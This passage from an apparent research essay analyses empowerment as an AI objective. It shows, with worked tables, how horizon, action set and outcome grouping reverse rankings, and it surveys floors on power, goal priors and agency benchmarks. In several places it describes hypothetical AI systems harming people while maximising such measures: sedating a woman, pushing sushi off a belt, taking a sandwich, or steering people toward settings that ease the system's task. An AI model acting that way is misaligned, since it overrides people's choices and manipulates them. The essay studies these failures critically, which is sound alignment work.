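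The Post wins 7 cells and the Course wins 5. The horizon, or how far ahead the AI system looks, affects the ranking only when every position counts separately and the person can make all the choices. Designers who agree to group by place therefore don't need to agree on the horizon. The action set affects the ranking only at five terms with every position separate, while the grouping affects it in every row.

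Of the 24 ways to change one setting in this table while keeping the other two fixed, 10 reverse the ranking. Changing the horizon reverses it in 1 case out of 6, changing the action set in 1 out of 6, and changing the grouping in 8 out of 12. Testing the settings one at a time can therefore mislead. A designer who started in the top left cell and varied only the action set would see no effect and might conclude that this setting was harmless, although the same change reverses the ranking at five terms.

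The score of 7 to 5 is weak evidence of which situation is better, because it depends on which settings the table includes. A fourth column, for occupation and specialism together, would favour the Course in all four rows, giving it a 9 to 7 lead.

### What no grouping can reverse

Some rankings hold however the designer groups outcomes. Suppose the horizon and action set are fixed and nothing depends on chance. Let X be the reachable set in one situation and Y the reachable set in another.

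If X contains Y, no grouping ranks X below Y. In X, the person can reach every group she can reach in Y, because every outcome in Y is also in X. The number of groups she can reach is therefore at least as large in X as in Y, and so is its logarithm.

If neither set contains the other, and each has at least two outcomes, some groupings rank X higher and others rank Y higher. For example, a grouping can put one outcome that belongs to X but not to Y in its own group and all other outcomes in a second group. The person can then reach both groups in X, which gives her 1 bit, but only the second group in Y, which gives her 0 bits. Isolating an outcome that belongs only to Y ranks Y higher instead.

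Suppose an AI system can give a woman either a rail pass to Leeds, York and London or a ticket to London or Paris, and it ranks the two by how many groups of cities she could reach. There are 15 ways to sort the four cities into groups. The rail pass ranks higher under 7 of them, the two tie under another 7, and the ticket ranks higher under only one. That one divides the cities into Britain and France, and it is probably the grouping most people would think of first. A designer who weighted all 15 groupings equally would give her the rail pass, even if her children lived in Paris.

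The Post and the Course have no positions in common, so neither reachable set contains the other, and some groupings will always favour the Post while others favour the Course. The disagreement would disappear if the school let trainees leave at any time for any of the 8 shops. The Course would then include everything the Post offers, and no grouping could rank the Course below the Post. If trainees had to give a term's notice, this would hold only from the second term onwards, because the shops would still be out of reach after one term. To rule out disagreement, the containment has to hold at every horizon and under every action set that someone might reasonably choose.

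*The Geometry of Empowerment* supplies a theorem that extends the first half of this result to worlds with chance. There, each way of behaving leads to a probability distribution over outcomes, so the reachable set becomes a set P of distributions. The theorem says that

E = min over q of (max over p in P of D(p‖q))

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / q(x)) measures in bits how far the distribution p is from the distribution q. Empowerment is the distance from the most central q to the farthest member of P, so it is a kind of radius. On the faulty panel, one button lights the red lamp 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The central distribution is an even chance of either lamp, and both buttons' distributions are 0.53 bits from it, so the panel's empowerment is 0.53 bits. If one situation's set contains another's, it still does after outcomes are grouped. Adding distributions to P can't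 shrink the radius, so the situation with the containing set still never ranks lower. The paper uses a discount factor and lets the agent react to events, but the argument doesn't depend on either.

The second half of the result fails when chance is involved. For example, a new panel might have one button that lights the red lamp 95% of the time and another that lights it 20% of the time. Neither this panel's set of distributions nor the faulty panel's contains the other, since only the new panel offers a 95% chance of red and only the faulty one offers a 90% chance of green. With the lamps counted separately, the faulty panel has 0.53 bits and the new one 0.48. The only other grouping merges the lamps and gives both panels 0. No grouping ranks the new panel higher, even though someone who wants the red lamp would be better off with it.

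A stronger guarantee holds when one set of futures that a person can bring about contains another. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, a study of AI systems that can only give advice, Oberman (2026) notes that one set contains another exactly when it is at least as good for every possible utility function. The larger set is at least as good because it includes whatever is best in the smaller one. Conversely, if a set lacks a future that another set has, some utility function scores that future above everything in the set that lacks it. Any measure that never falls when the set grows, such as empowerment or POWER, will rank the larger set at least as high. Such measures can contradict one another only where neither set contains the other, as in Oberman's example of a wealthy person who can't leave the house and a poor one who can go anywhere.

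A related theorem by Turner and colleagues settles more cases because its condition is weaker. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates it, a situation has at least as much POWER as another, for most ways of distributing rewards among the states, if it contains a relabelled copy of the other's options. A company with 12 shops would then outrank a company with 8 shops in entirely different towns. This again treats the towns as interchangeable, which they may not be to the clerk.

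### Traces of the AI system's own actions

If the description of the world is detailed enough, one reachable set almost never contains another. Suppose an AI system can leave a woman in a room with the door either bolted from outside or unbolted. The bolt is across in every state she can bring about in the bolted room and in none she can bring about in the unbolted room. Neither reachable set therefore contains the other, even though the unbolted room seems to offer everything the bolted room does and the corridor as well. This means some grouping of states must favour the bolted room. For example, if "bolt across and woman at the window" is one group and everything else is another, the bolted room gives her 1 bit and the unbolted room gives her 0.

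The mathematics allows this grouping, though nobody would defend it. Letting her work the bolt herself wouldn't solve the problem, because the system's log, the wear on the metal and the warmth of the motor would still differ. At full detail, almost any two actions by the AI system leave different traces, and the person can seldom erase them all.

To recover the obvious ranking, a designer has to merge states that differ only in such traces. The theorem then applies to groups instead of states. Suppose everyone agrees on a finest grouping and accepts only groupings that merge its groups further. Then if one situation can reach every group that another can, it never ranks below the other.

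Ignoring the position of a door bolt is easy to justify, because the bolt matters only for whether the person can get out, and her own position already shows that. It is harder to justify ignoring whether the system has read her diary, even though the only difference this leaves in the world may be an entry in the system's memory. Merging "diary read" with "diary unread" treats the two situations as equal, though she might object more to having her diary read than to losing the use of a room. So even the rankings that stay the same under every remaining choice of grouping depend on an earlier decision about what to ignore.

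### Death, confinement and smaller losses

Death is the clearest case on which the settings might agree. Salge and colleagues say that, under the measure, zero empowerment is equivalent to the agent's death. A dead person can bring about only one outcome, the one that will happen anyway. That outcome falls into a single group under any grouping, so her empowerment is 0 bits at any horizon and with any action set. Since empowerment can't be negative, no setting ranks her death above anything else.

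A small example from Jung and colleagues has a state of this kind. An agent has two actions and three possible states, and it can never leave the third. The table gives the effective number of reachable outcomes, which is 2 raised to the power of empowerment in bits.

| Starting state | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1.71 | 2.17 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 2.02 |
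| State 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| State 3, no way out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

States 1 and 2 change places between the first and second steps, while the state with no way out stays last throughout.

But ranking death last gives only limited protection, because other situations can tie with it. Grouping by place gives the Course 0 bits, since the trainee never leaves the building, so an AI system using that grouping would count her death there as no loss. A long horizon can cause the same problem. If the outcome is a person's own condition 150 years from now, everybody scores 0, and the measure scores dying today the same as dying at ninety. Averaging over horizons with a discount factor would fix the problem with the long horizon, because the early years would count, but not the problem with grouping by place.

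Confinement gives similar results. Salge and colleagues point out that, over one step, an agent in a room with walls one step away has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field. From the centre of a 3×3 room, an agent can reach 5 cells in one step, the same as outside. In two steps it can reach 9 cells in the room and 13 outside, and in ten steps 9 and 221. If the outcome is the agent's location, the open field contains everything the room offers, so no grouping of locations can rank the room higher, though a short horizon can make the two equal.

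Confinement can rank above freedom when the confined person has something that the free person lacks. For example, the board of switches scored 9 bits behind closed doors, while access to four rooms scored 3.70. If the robot had opened the doors and left the switches working, the open room would have contained everything the closed one did, and no grouping could have favoured the closed doors. If the measure counts pages, a prisoner with a pen and a stack of paper can outrank a free person who can't write. Confinement scores near zero under nearly every setting only if it is permanent and close to total, with no way to write, speak to anyone or move anything that the measure counts.

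The result depends much more on the settings when the loss is temporary. Suppose an AI system could sedate the woman for the first term, and she would then wake in good health with her place in the shop or the school still open. The scores below are in bits, with every position counted separately and all the choices available.

| Horizon | Post | Post after sedation | Course | Course after sedation |
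|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 term | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 terms | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 terms | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

With a horizon of one term, the measure rates sedation as bad as death. With a horizon of six terms, sedation doesn't lower the score in either situation, so the system would have no reason to avoid it. At five terms, the system would choose to sedate her and then send her on the Course, which scores 4 bits, over leaving her awake in the Post, which scores 3. Other versions of the measure do penalize the lost term. Sedation lowers the Post's five-term score from 15 bits to 12 when the measure counts whole paths, and from 3 bits to 2.4 when it averages over horizons with a discount factor of 0.8.

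No setting ranks sedation above the same life without it, because a person who is awake could also choose to do nothing for a term. The settings disagree about how much the loss counts against other things. The same applies to a narrower career. If the school closed one of its two occupations, the Course's five-term score would fall from 5 bits to 4 when every position counts, from 1 bit to 0 by occupation, and not at all by place. If the remaining occupation could also be practised in a second town, she would have 16 specialisms in each of two towns instead of 32 in one. The old and new versions of the Course would then tie at 5 bits when every position counts, but the old one would lead by 1 bit to 0 by occupation, and the new one would lead by 1 bit to 0 by place.

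The settings can therefore agree that taking something away from a person, without changing anything else, never makes her more empowered. They disagree once she gets something in exchange, as she does in most decisions that anyone would want help with.

### Experiments that vary a setting

No published study appears to have counted how often defensible settings rank the same situations differently. Several have varied one setting for other purposes.

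In *On Preferred States of Agents* (2008), Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv varied the horizon and compared empowerment with closeness centrality, which is higher for a state when the shortest routes from it to all other states are shorter. Their first world was a grid with a box that the agent could push, and they used horizons of 3, 5 and 7 steps. The two measures agreed closely wherever the box was within the horizon. Where the box was farther away, empowerment was the same everywhere, because the calculation didn't reach it. Their second world was a random network of 400,000 points in which a few points had very many connections. They tried horizons from 2 to 7 steps, and at the longest horizons almost every point had the same empowerment, because an agent could get from almost any point to almost any other.

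Salge and colleagues describe the same effect in a maze of 100 squares. At one step, a square's score depends only on how many walls are next to it. At five steps, scores range from 3.46 to 5.52 bits. At 100 steps, the agent can reach every square from every other, so they all score log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. In a finite world where every move can be undone, changing the horizon can therefore erase a ranking as well as reverse it.

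In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, changing the discount factor moves the most empowered position. In one of its grids, a wall with a narrow door divides a room in two. Empowerment is highest in the middle of each half at a discount factor of 0.5, and around the door at 0.95. A person can do the most from the middle of a room when time is short, but gains from being near the door when there is more time.

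*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) trained agents to seek empowerment before giving them a task, then tested how quickly they learned to reach each possible goal. Performance suffered when the horizon was too short or too long, and the best length depended on the environment, but the discount factor made little difference. This doesn't show that rankings are stable, because two discount factors could prepare an agent equally well and still rank two particular states differently.

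Results from different papers are also hard to combine. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) observes that earlier work differs on what counts as the agent's behaviour and on how to sample the future state. If two papers rank similar situations differently, the cause could be the world, the setting or the version of the measure.

### Disagreement between related measures

Better figures exist for disagreement between empowerment and other measures of power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives examples designed to make empowerment and POWER disagree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead tested how often three measures agree across 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with 50 states.

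In each state, the person had 8 actions and there were 5 possible outcomes. A random table gave the probability of each outcome for each action, and every outcome was a possible goal. The researchers computed empowerment and what they call goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about the person's goal from what happened. They also computed the minimum goal revelation that her goal-based power guarantees. This minimum always rises with goal-based power, so the two rank the states in the same order.

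They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of states the same way, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they agree on none.

| Measures compared | Average Kendall's tau | Environments with the same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and goal-based power | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and goal-based power | 0.58 | not reported |

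A tau of 0.58 means that empowerment and goal-based power put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order and the rest in opposite orders. Measures agreed on the best state roughly half the time, far above the 2% that random choices among 50 states would give. When they disagreed, one measure's top state usually still ranked high on the other. The state with the most goal-based power was in the top tenth for goal revelation in 88.2% of environments, and the state with the most goal revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

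The researchers point out that these environments favoured agreement because they contained nothing like the board of switches. Everything a person could influence was something she might want. Agreement also fell as the environments grew. Tau between empowerment and goal revelation was 0.86 with 4 actions and 3 outcomes, and 0.70 with 12 actions and 8 outcomes. A person's life has far more actions and outcomes, but five small configurations are too few to predict how far agreement would fall.

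A case in *The Geometry of Empowerment* shows why measures disagree even when every outcome is worth something. A state with two reliable options can have more empowerment than a state with three less reliable ones, even though the three options serve an average person better. For example, a person in one situation can choose either of two outcomes and be certain to get it. In another, she can aim for any of three outcomes, and she gets the one she aims for 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The first situation has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 0.66. If the value of each outcome to her is drawn at random between 0 and 1, she can expect a value of 0.667 in the first situation and 0.675 in the second.

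The simulations compare different measures rather than different settings of one measure. Each environment lasted a single step, so there was no horizon to vary, and all the calculations used the same five outcomes. The simulations therefore show that reasonable definitions of power can disagree often, even in cases that weren't specially constructed, but not how often two horizons or two groupings of outcomes would disagree. A researcher could find out by generating random worlds and scoring each one under many settings. The answer would depend on which settings the researcher included, as it did in the table of 12 cells.

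### The cost of optimising the wrong grouping

Counting reversals treats a narrow miss and a disaster alike. The bound by Csaky from the section on grouping limits the size of the loss instead. Let S(u) be the score that the AI system maximises for a situation u, let T(u) be the score that was appropriate, and let D(u) = S(u) − T(u). If the system picks a situation whose S is within η of the highest available, then

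loss in T ≤ η + (largest D − smallest D)

The term in brackets is the spread. To see why the bound holds, call the chosen situation u and the one with the highest T v. Then

T(v) − T(u) = [S(v) − S(u)] + [D(u) − D(v)]

The first bracket is at most η, because u was nearly the best according to S. The second can't exceed the spread. Csaky also shows that the loss equals the bound in some cases, so the bound can't be improved in general.

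The next table applies the bound to the Post and the Course at five terms with all the choices available. The system always finds the highest score, so η is 0.

| The system counts | It should have counted | It chooses | Spread | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | Occupations | Course | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Positions | Places | Course | 5 bits | 3 bits |
| Occupations | Positions | Course | 1 bit | 0 bits |
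| Occupations | Places | Course | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| Places | Positions | Post | 5 bits | 2 bits |
| Places | Occupations | Post | 4 bits | 1 bit |

Counting positions instead of occupations changes the Post's score by 3 bits and the Course's by 4. Although large, these changes differ by only 1 bit, so the system makes the same choice. Counting places instead of positions leaves the Post's score unchanged but lowers the Course's by 5 bits, which reverses the ranking.

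The equation also gives a test that a designer who is unsure between two groupings can run without deciding which is right. If the chosen situation leads every alternative by more than the spread, it is the best choice under both scores. The Course leads by 2 bits when the system counts positions, which is more than the 1-bit spread between positions and occupations but less than the 5-bit spread between positions and places.

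The bound is less helpful for judging how serious a mistake is, because a bit under one grouping may be worth much more to a person than a bit under another. In the last row of the table, the loss is 1 bit, the smallest nonzero loss in the table. But that bit is her whole choice of occupation, and without it she will be a clerk whatever she does.

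## Ways of choosing the settings

A designer cannot determine which settings to use by any calculation in bits, so someone has to choose them on other grounds. Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect in the measure.

### Whether value judgments in the settings are a defect

The main defence of empowerment is that a designer has to specify very little. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell argues that a safe AI system doesn't need a detailed, accurate model of human values and only has to empower people. He thinks the values that differ most from empowerment are also the most likely to change, so building a mistaken version of them into a powerful system could be disastrous. On this view, picking a horizon commits people to much less than writing down what they should want.

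A horizon is a single number that anyone can read and question, but a grouping contains far more information. There are about 1.6 × 10³⁵ ways to sort the 8 shops and 32 specialisms into groups, so picking one takes the equivalent of 117 yes-or-no answers. Ranking the same 40 positions from best to worst takes about 159, so an unrestricted choice of grouping supplies almost three-quarters as much information as a full ranking. A designer can shorten the task with a simple rule, such as "group by occupation", and can use one grouping for many people.

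Cannell also considers whether errors in approximating empowerment could spoil it. He replies that developers are unlikely to use bad approximations, because these would handicap a selfish AI system just as much. This is a fair answer for errors of computation, but not for the choice of settings. Counting places instead of occupations changes what is being measured, not how accurately it is measured. A system that counted places could be just as capable, so testing its competence wouldn't reveal the difference.

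One commenter on the essay could not work out how to spend $1 trillion on empowering a pet turtle. The everyday concept of empowerment gives little guidance in unfamiliar cases, so the commenter proposed that people work out the formula themselves, write it down and train the AI system on worked examples, which would at least make the settings visible.

Researchers have had a similar argument about impact measures, which penalise an AI system for changing the world more than its task requires, for example by breaking a vase on the way across a room. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind said that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values, a point she credited to Rohin Shah. If a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, it has done harm only if someone wanted that particular water.

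Designers can put human preferences into the measure through how it represents the world or how it weights reachable options. Krakovna didn't think this mattered much. She conceded that learning those preferences might be no easier than learning human values in general, but she saw a possible advantage in that people could more easily interpret an objective with a separate part for limiting impact.

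That advantage disappears if the people affected never see the settings. Suppose an AI system sends a woman to the Post because it scores 3 bits and the Course scores 0. She could check the arithmetic and find no mistake, but to object effectively she would have to know that the system counts places and ignores occupations. An official who announced such a policy would have to defend it, but an engineer who set it in a configuration file might never be asked to. Heitzig and Potham avoid part of this problem by openly calling their parameters normative. They also call for independent testers to attack the whole approach.

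Strong optimisation makes a bad setting more dangerous. A person can ignore an empowerment score that seems wrong, but a system that maximises the score acts on every trade-off the settings imply. Heitzig and Potham expect their own metrics to miss some important aspects of power, which full maximisation could damage. They therefore let the system choose partly at random:

probability of an action ∝ 2^(b × score)

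The number b sets how strongly the system maximises. If one of two actions scores 2 bits more than the other, the system picks it 53% of the time when b is 0.1, 80% when b is 1, and 99.9% when b is 5. A low b limits the damage if the other settings are bad, but it also reduces the benefit if they are good, and it leaves part of the person's life to chance.

Krakovna's position seems right to us as far as it goes, because a measure that ignored everything people care about would be no use to them. The value judgments become a defect when they are hidden, or when a system optimises so hard that nobody can correct them.

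### Tuning, axioms and facts

Designers can try different settings until the system's behaviour looks right, as Jung and colleagues did with horizons for pendulums. This assumes that they can recognise good behaviour and that the tests resemble the situations the system will meet.

Choosing settings by test results alone can mislead, because a measure can pass a test for the wrong reason. Krakovna described a small simulated world in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who will eat it, while a robot does an unrelated task. A robot rewarded for keeping many states reachable has a reason to push the sushi off the belt, because eating it removes every option that involves the sushi. A simpler measure that might have been expected to cause the same interference penalised the robot only for losing the ability to return to the starting state. It passed the test, but only because the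 robot could never return to that state whatever it did, so every action received the same penalty.

Deriving the settings from axioms lets critics who dislike a result look for the axiom that led to it and dispute that more general claim. But the axioms for goal-based power do not determine the exponent or the discount factors, and some of the axioms are judgments about what matters.

Facts can narrow the choice of settings. In an alternative version of their measure, Heitzig and Potham first combine each person's power across her lifetime, using a discount factor that could reflect her life expectancy. If the risk of death were the same every year, the yearly factor would be 0.98 for someone who could expect to live 50 more years and 0.975 for someone who could expect 40. An option thirty years away would keep 55% of its weight for the first person and 47% for the second.

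Using life expectancy to weight a person's distant options requires a judgment about fairness as well as mortality data. Poor people die younger on average than rich people, so a system that used each person's own life expectancy would give less weight to a poor student's distant options, including those that training opens up, than to a rich student's. The designer could instead use the same figure for everyone of the student's age, and would have to decide which approach is fairer.

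### Learning the settings from human behaviour

Data about people could replace some of the designer's guesses about what those people can do. Heitzig and Potham sketch a model that mixes habit with imperfect choice, and the AI system might estimate the person's reliability, β, by observing her.

Choices alone can't reveal β, however. Suppose a man chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time. In the standard model, the probability that he chooses tea is

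1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where d is how much more he values tea than coffee. The figure of 73% fits β = 1 and d = 1, but it fits β = 2 and d = 0.5 equally well. The system can't tell whether he is careless with a strong preference or careful with a weak one.

Goal-based power requires a model of how a person acts when she has a given goal. To learn this from records of her behaviour, someone has to know which goal she had at the time, and empowerment was supposed to avoid that problem. Heitzig and Potham avoid relying on people's actual goals partly because goals change and may not be identifiable from behaviour. The same difficulty affects the data for their behaviour model.

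Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning goals, for example by asking volunteers to find a particular room in an unfamiliar building. This would give a good estimate of how often people get lost, but it would reveal much less about how a woman would act if she wanted to leave her husband, because researchers can't give her that goal for an experiment.

A designer could learn how to group outcomes by asking people which ones they regard as different. People may agree more about this than about which outcomes they prefer, but averaging their answers would still impose the majority's distinctions on everyone. If most people said that two shops in different towns were much the same, the system would treat them as one outcome, even for a woman whose mother is ill in one of the towns.

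### A prior over goals that updates

Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course between ignoring a person's goals and relying on a guess about them. The system starts with a prior, a set of weights expressing how likely she is to have each goal, and updates it as it observes her. Her power becomes

I = log₂ Σ w(g) × C(g)^ζ

where w(g) is the current weight of goal g, and C(g) and ζ are her capability and the exponent, as before. If the weights are equal and never change, the ranking is the same as in the original measure. If all the weight falls on one goal, the score is ζ × log₂ C, and the system becomes an ordinary assistant that tries to achieve that goal. The exponent then no longer affects the ranking, and neither does the number of variants on the list.

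Suppose the list contains each shop and each specialism, delay hardly matters, and all 40 goals start with equal weight. The shops together have 20% of the weight, so the system chooses the Course. It will choose the Post once they have more than half. The person then starts reading advertisements for shop work, and the system assumes she is twice as likely to read one if she wants to work in a shop. Each advertisement doubles the odds in favour of the shops at the full learning rate, while at a quarter of that rate it takes four advertisements to double them.

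| Advertisements read | Weight on shops, no learning | Weight on shops, quarter rate | Weight on shops, full rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 67% |
| 8 | 20% | 50% | 98% |
| 12 | 20% | 67% | 99.9% |

A designer can move gradually from a system that ignores a person's goals to one that acts on its best guess about them. Heitzig and Potham also mention an unlearning rate, which would give old evidence less weight over time in case the person changes her mind.

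Evidence makes the initial goal list matter less, but it can't correct every mistake. A goal missing from the list starts with no weight, and updating never gives it any. The evidence may also reflect her circumstances more than her wishes. If the system places her in the Post, she will probably see more advertisements for shop work and fewer for training, and the system may treat her reading as confirmation that it chose well.

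Faster learning also removes some of the protection that made empowerment attractive. Once the system is 98% sure that she wants a shop, it has little reason to keep any specialism open in case it is wrong. *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* describes a similar proposal, in which a penalty on an AI system's impact phases out as the system gathers evidence about what people value. In both schemes, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough.

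### Acting only when the settings agree

A cautious designer could choose a range of defensible settings and let the system act only when they all favour the same action. The designer then doesn't have to pick one combination, and the method works well when one situation offers everything another does and more. But a wide range would often prevent the system from acting. The 12 combinations of settings tried earlier split 7 to 5 between the Post and the Course, so a system that required agreement would choose neither.

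The random environments that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated show roughly how often a system that required measures to agree would be unable to choose. If it required only empowerment and goal-based power to agree, this would happen in about 21% of pairs of states. Adding more measures or settings could raise that share but not lower it.

Inaction isn't neutral either. If the person will start work in the Post unless the system intervenes, and the system intervenes only when the settings agree, she gets the Post whenever they disagree. The designer also has to decide which settings to include in the range. An eccentric grouping can block an obviously good action, while leaving out an unusual but reasonable one can mean ignoring the person who needs it.

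The rule is more useful for narrowing a choice than for making it. A system could discard any option that scores lower than some alternative under every setting, then show the person the rest. Someone choosing among a hundred courses might be glad to see only the twelve that remain.

### Maximising empowerment or setting a floor

Some of these problems come from having the system maximise empowerment. A designer can instead set a floor on empowerment, forbidding actions that leave a person with too little and choosing among the rest in some other way. The next table compares the two approaches for the Post and the Course, assuming she can make all the training choices.

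| What the measure counts | Maximising chooses | Floor of 1 bit allows | Floor of 2 bits allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions after one term | Post | Both | Post |
| Positions after five terms | Course | Both | Both |
| Occupations after five terms | Course | Course | Neither |
| Places after five terms | Post | Post | Post |

If the system counts positions and the floor is 1 bit, both situations pass whether the horizon is one term or five. Raising the floor to 2 bits makes the horizon matter again. With either floor, the result still depends on the grouping, because the Post offers no choice of occupation and the Course offers no choice of place.

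A floor also allows a person to spend some of her options. An assistant that maximised her savings would never let her buy a house, but one with a floor could help her buy it if enough remained. The level of the floor determines how much she may give up. A floor high enough to protect her from a swindler could also stop her from joining a religious order or giving most of her money away.

Heitzig and Potham propose measuring the floor from the person's present power. In the simplest versions, her long-term power must never fall, or must never fall below its level when the system started. If the system raised her power from 3 bits to 5, only the second rule would let the system bring it back down to 3. They warn that such rules can be impossible to satisfy. If she has a progressive illness, for example, every available action may leave her with less power than before.

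Their more detailed version permits an action only if her expected long-term power is at least what it would be if her present power continued unchanged. For one person, with their other parameters set to 1, the condition is

expected Σ γᵗ × 2^(−η × Pₜ) ≤ 2^(−η × P) / (1 − γ)

P is her present power and Pₜ is her power t steps after the action takes effect. As before, η controls how strongly the system avoids uneven power. Within this limit, the system could assist her in the usual way by inferring what she wants. It would have to learn her preferences again, but a wrong guess could do only limited damage.

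The limit itself depends on the settings. Suppose she now has 3 bits. One action puts her in training that leaves her with 1 bit for five terms and 5 bits from then on. Another action is a gamble that will permanently leave her with either 5 bits or 0 bits. The table shows when the condition permits each action.

| η | Training allowed if γ is at least | Gamble allowed if the chance of losing everything is at most |
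|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.882 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.956 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.988 | 1.5% |

With η at 1, the system may take almost a one-in-ten chance of permanently removing all her choices. Raising η to 2 reduces this risk but also rules out the training unless the system is very patient. Making the floor stricter about gambles also makes it stricter about temporary sacrifices, unless the designer changes another parameter too.

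The formula also has a weakness near the end of the modelled period. The right-hand side is calculated as if her power continued for ever, but Heitzig and Potham's world model has a last step. With γ = 0.99 and η = 1, the condition would allow her power to fall by up to 6.6 bits when only that step remains. Comparing her future with the same number of steps at her present power would fix this.

A floor on power can also lead an AI system to interfere with people. Krakovna pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping states reachable might take away a person's sandwich, because once she eats it, nobody can do anything else with it. Using empowerment directly as an impact measure would have the same problem. A rule that forbids any fall in power could leave the system with no permitted action except stopping her from eating the sandwich.

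Krakovna proposes fixing this by comparing the result with what would have happened if the AI system had done nothing. The person would have eaten the sandwich anyway, so the system isn't responsible for the loss. But as she acknowledged, doing nothing is well defined only in simple simulations. If a robot is halfway down the stairs with a patient in its arms, doing nothing could mean standing still, putting the patient down or letting go.

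A designer could instead protect each goal separately by forbidding any action that reduces her chance of attaining any goal on the list. This rule needs no exponent and no exchange rate between goals, and listing a goal eight times has the same effect as listing it once. However, the system can seldom act, because helping with one goal usually takes time or money from another. The rule would forbid even moving her from the Post to the Course if she lost access to a single shop.

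### Letting people see and contest the settings

The people affected could choose the settings themselves, but few could say whether they wanted an η of 1 or 2. A designer would have to show them what each setting does in cases they understand, such as a training course or a risky operation, and infer the settings from their answers. This would mean learning their preferences, though a few questions may be enough. The method doesn't work for a baby or someone in a coma, and a person may later regret the horizon she chose at eighteen. An AI system that explained the options could also steer people towards settings that made its own task easier.

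No published system appears to let people set or contest the horizon, action set or grouping used to measure their empowerment. Recent research has made more progress on the related problem of describing a person's agency without reducing it to one number.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by acting in one's environment. It tests AI assistants for six behaviours that can support this capacity: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries. Language models write and check 3,000 simulated requests, and a language model then scores each assistant's answers. For a subset of the answers, the paper also compares scores given by four leading models with those given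 by 468 people.

The 25 language models tested showed low to moderate support for agency. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest at avoiding value manipulation, so a user who cared mostly about keeping her own values would rank the models differently. In the value-manipulation tests, a simulated user has an unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromes, that conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money. The assistant does well if it helps the user follow the unusual value. An assistant that maximised empowerment would probably do badly, since money usually keeps more options open.

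Each behaviour still has its own settings. For encouraging learning, an answer starts with 10 points and loses 7 for giving away the solution, 4 for asking no guiding questions and 4 for leaving out necessary background. An answer that gives away the solution but is otherwise excellent scores 3, while one that withholds the solution but lacks both questions and background scores 2. Raising the penalty for giving away the solution from 7 to 9 would reverse their order. Sturgeon and colleagues say that their criteria aren't objective or definitive, and they discourage anyone from treating the results as a score to maximise. They have published the test so that others can adapt it, so critics can change a penalty and see how the results change.

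Other researchers divide agency differently. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) separates forming intentions, carrying them out, adapting, and setting boundaries, and asks whether the person, the chatbot or both together do each. *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (2026) distinguishes learners' authority over the task, over which thinking they do themselves, and over when and how the AI system helps. It argues that people negotiate a balance among these, and that adding controls can't simply increase all three.

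*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classifies human agency in 250,000 conversations on a single five-level scale, from tasks the AI system handles alone to tasks that need continuous human involvement. A single scale makes so many conversations easier to compare, but it can give very different situations the same rating. A man who gladly hands over his tax return and a man who can't work out how to take part would both be placed at the lowest level.

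Keeping the dimensions separate can help a person decide for herself, though it doesn't settle how an AI system should trade one against another. The system could tell her that the Post offers eight places and one occupation, while the Course offers two occupations, 32 specialisms and one place, and then ask which she wants, without calculating a single score for either. When she has time to answer, asking her is better than any default the designer could choose. An assistant that makes hundreds of small decisions a day can't ask about all of them, so it would still need default settings, and she would need a way to see and change them.
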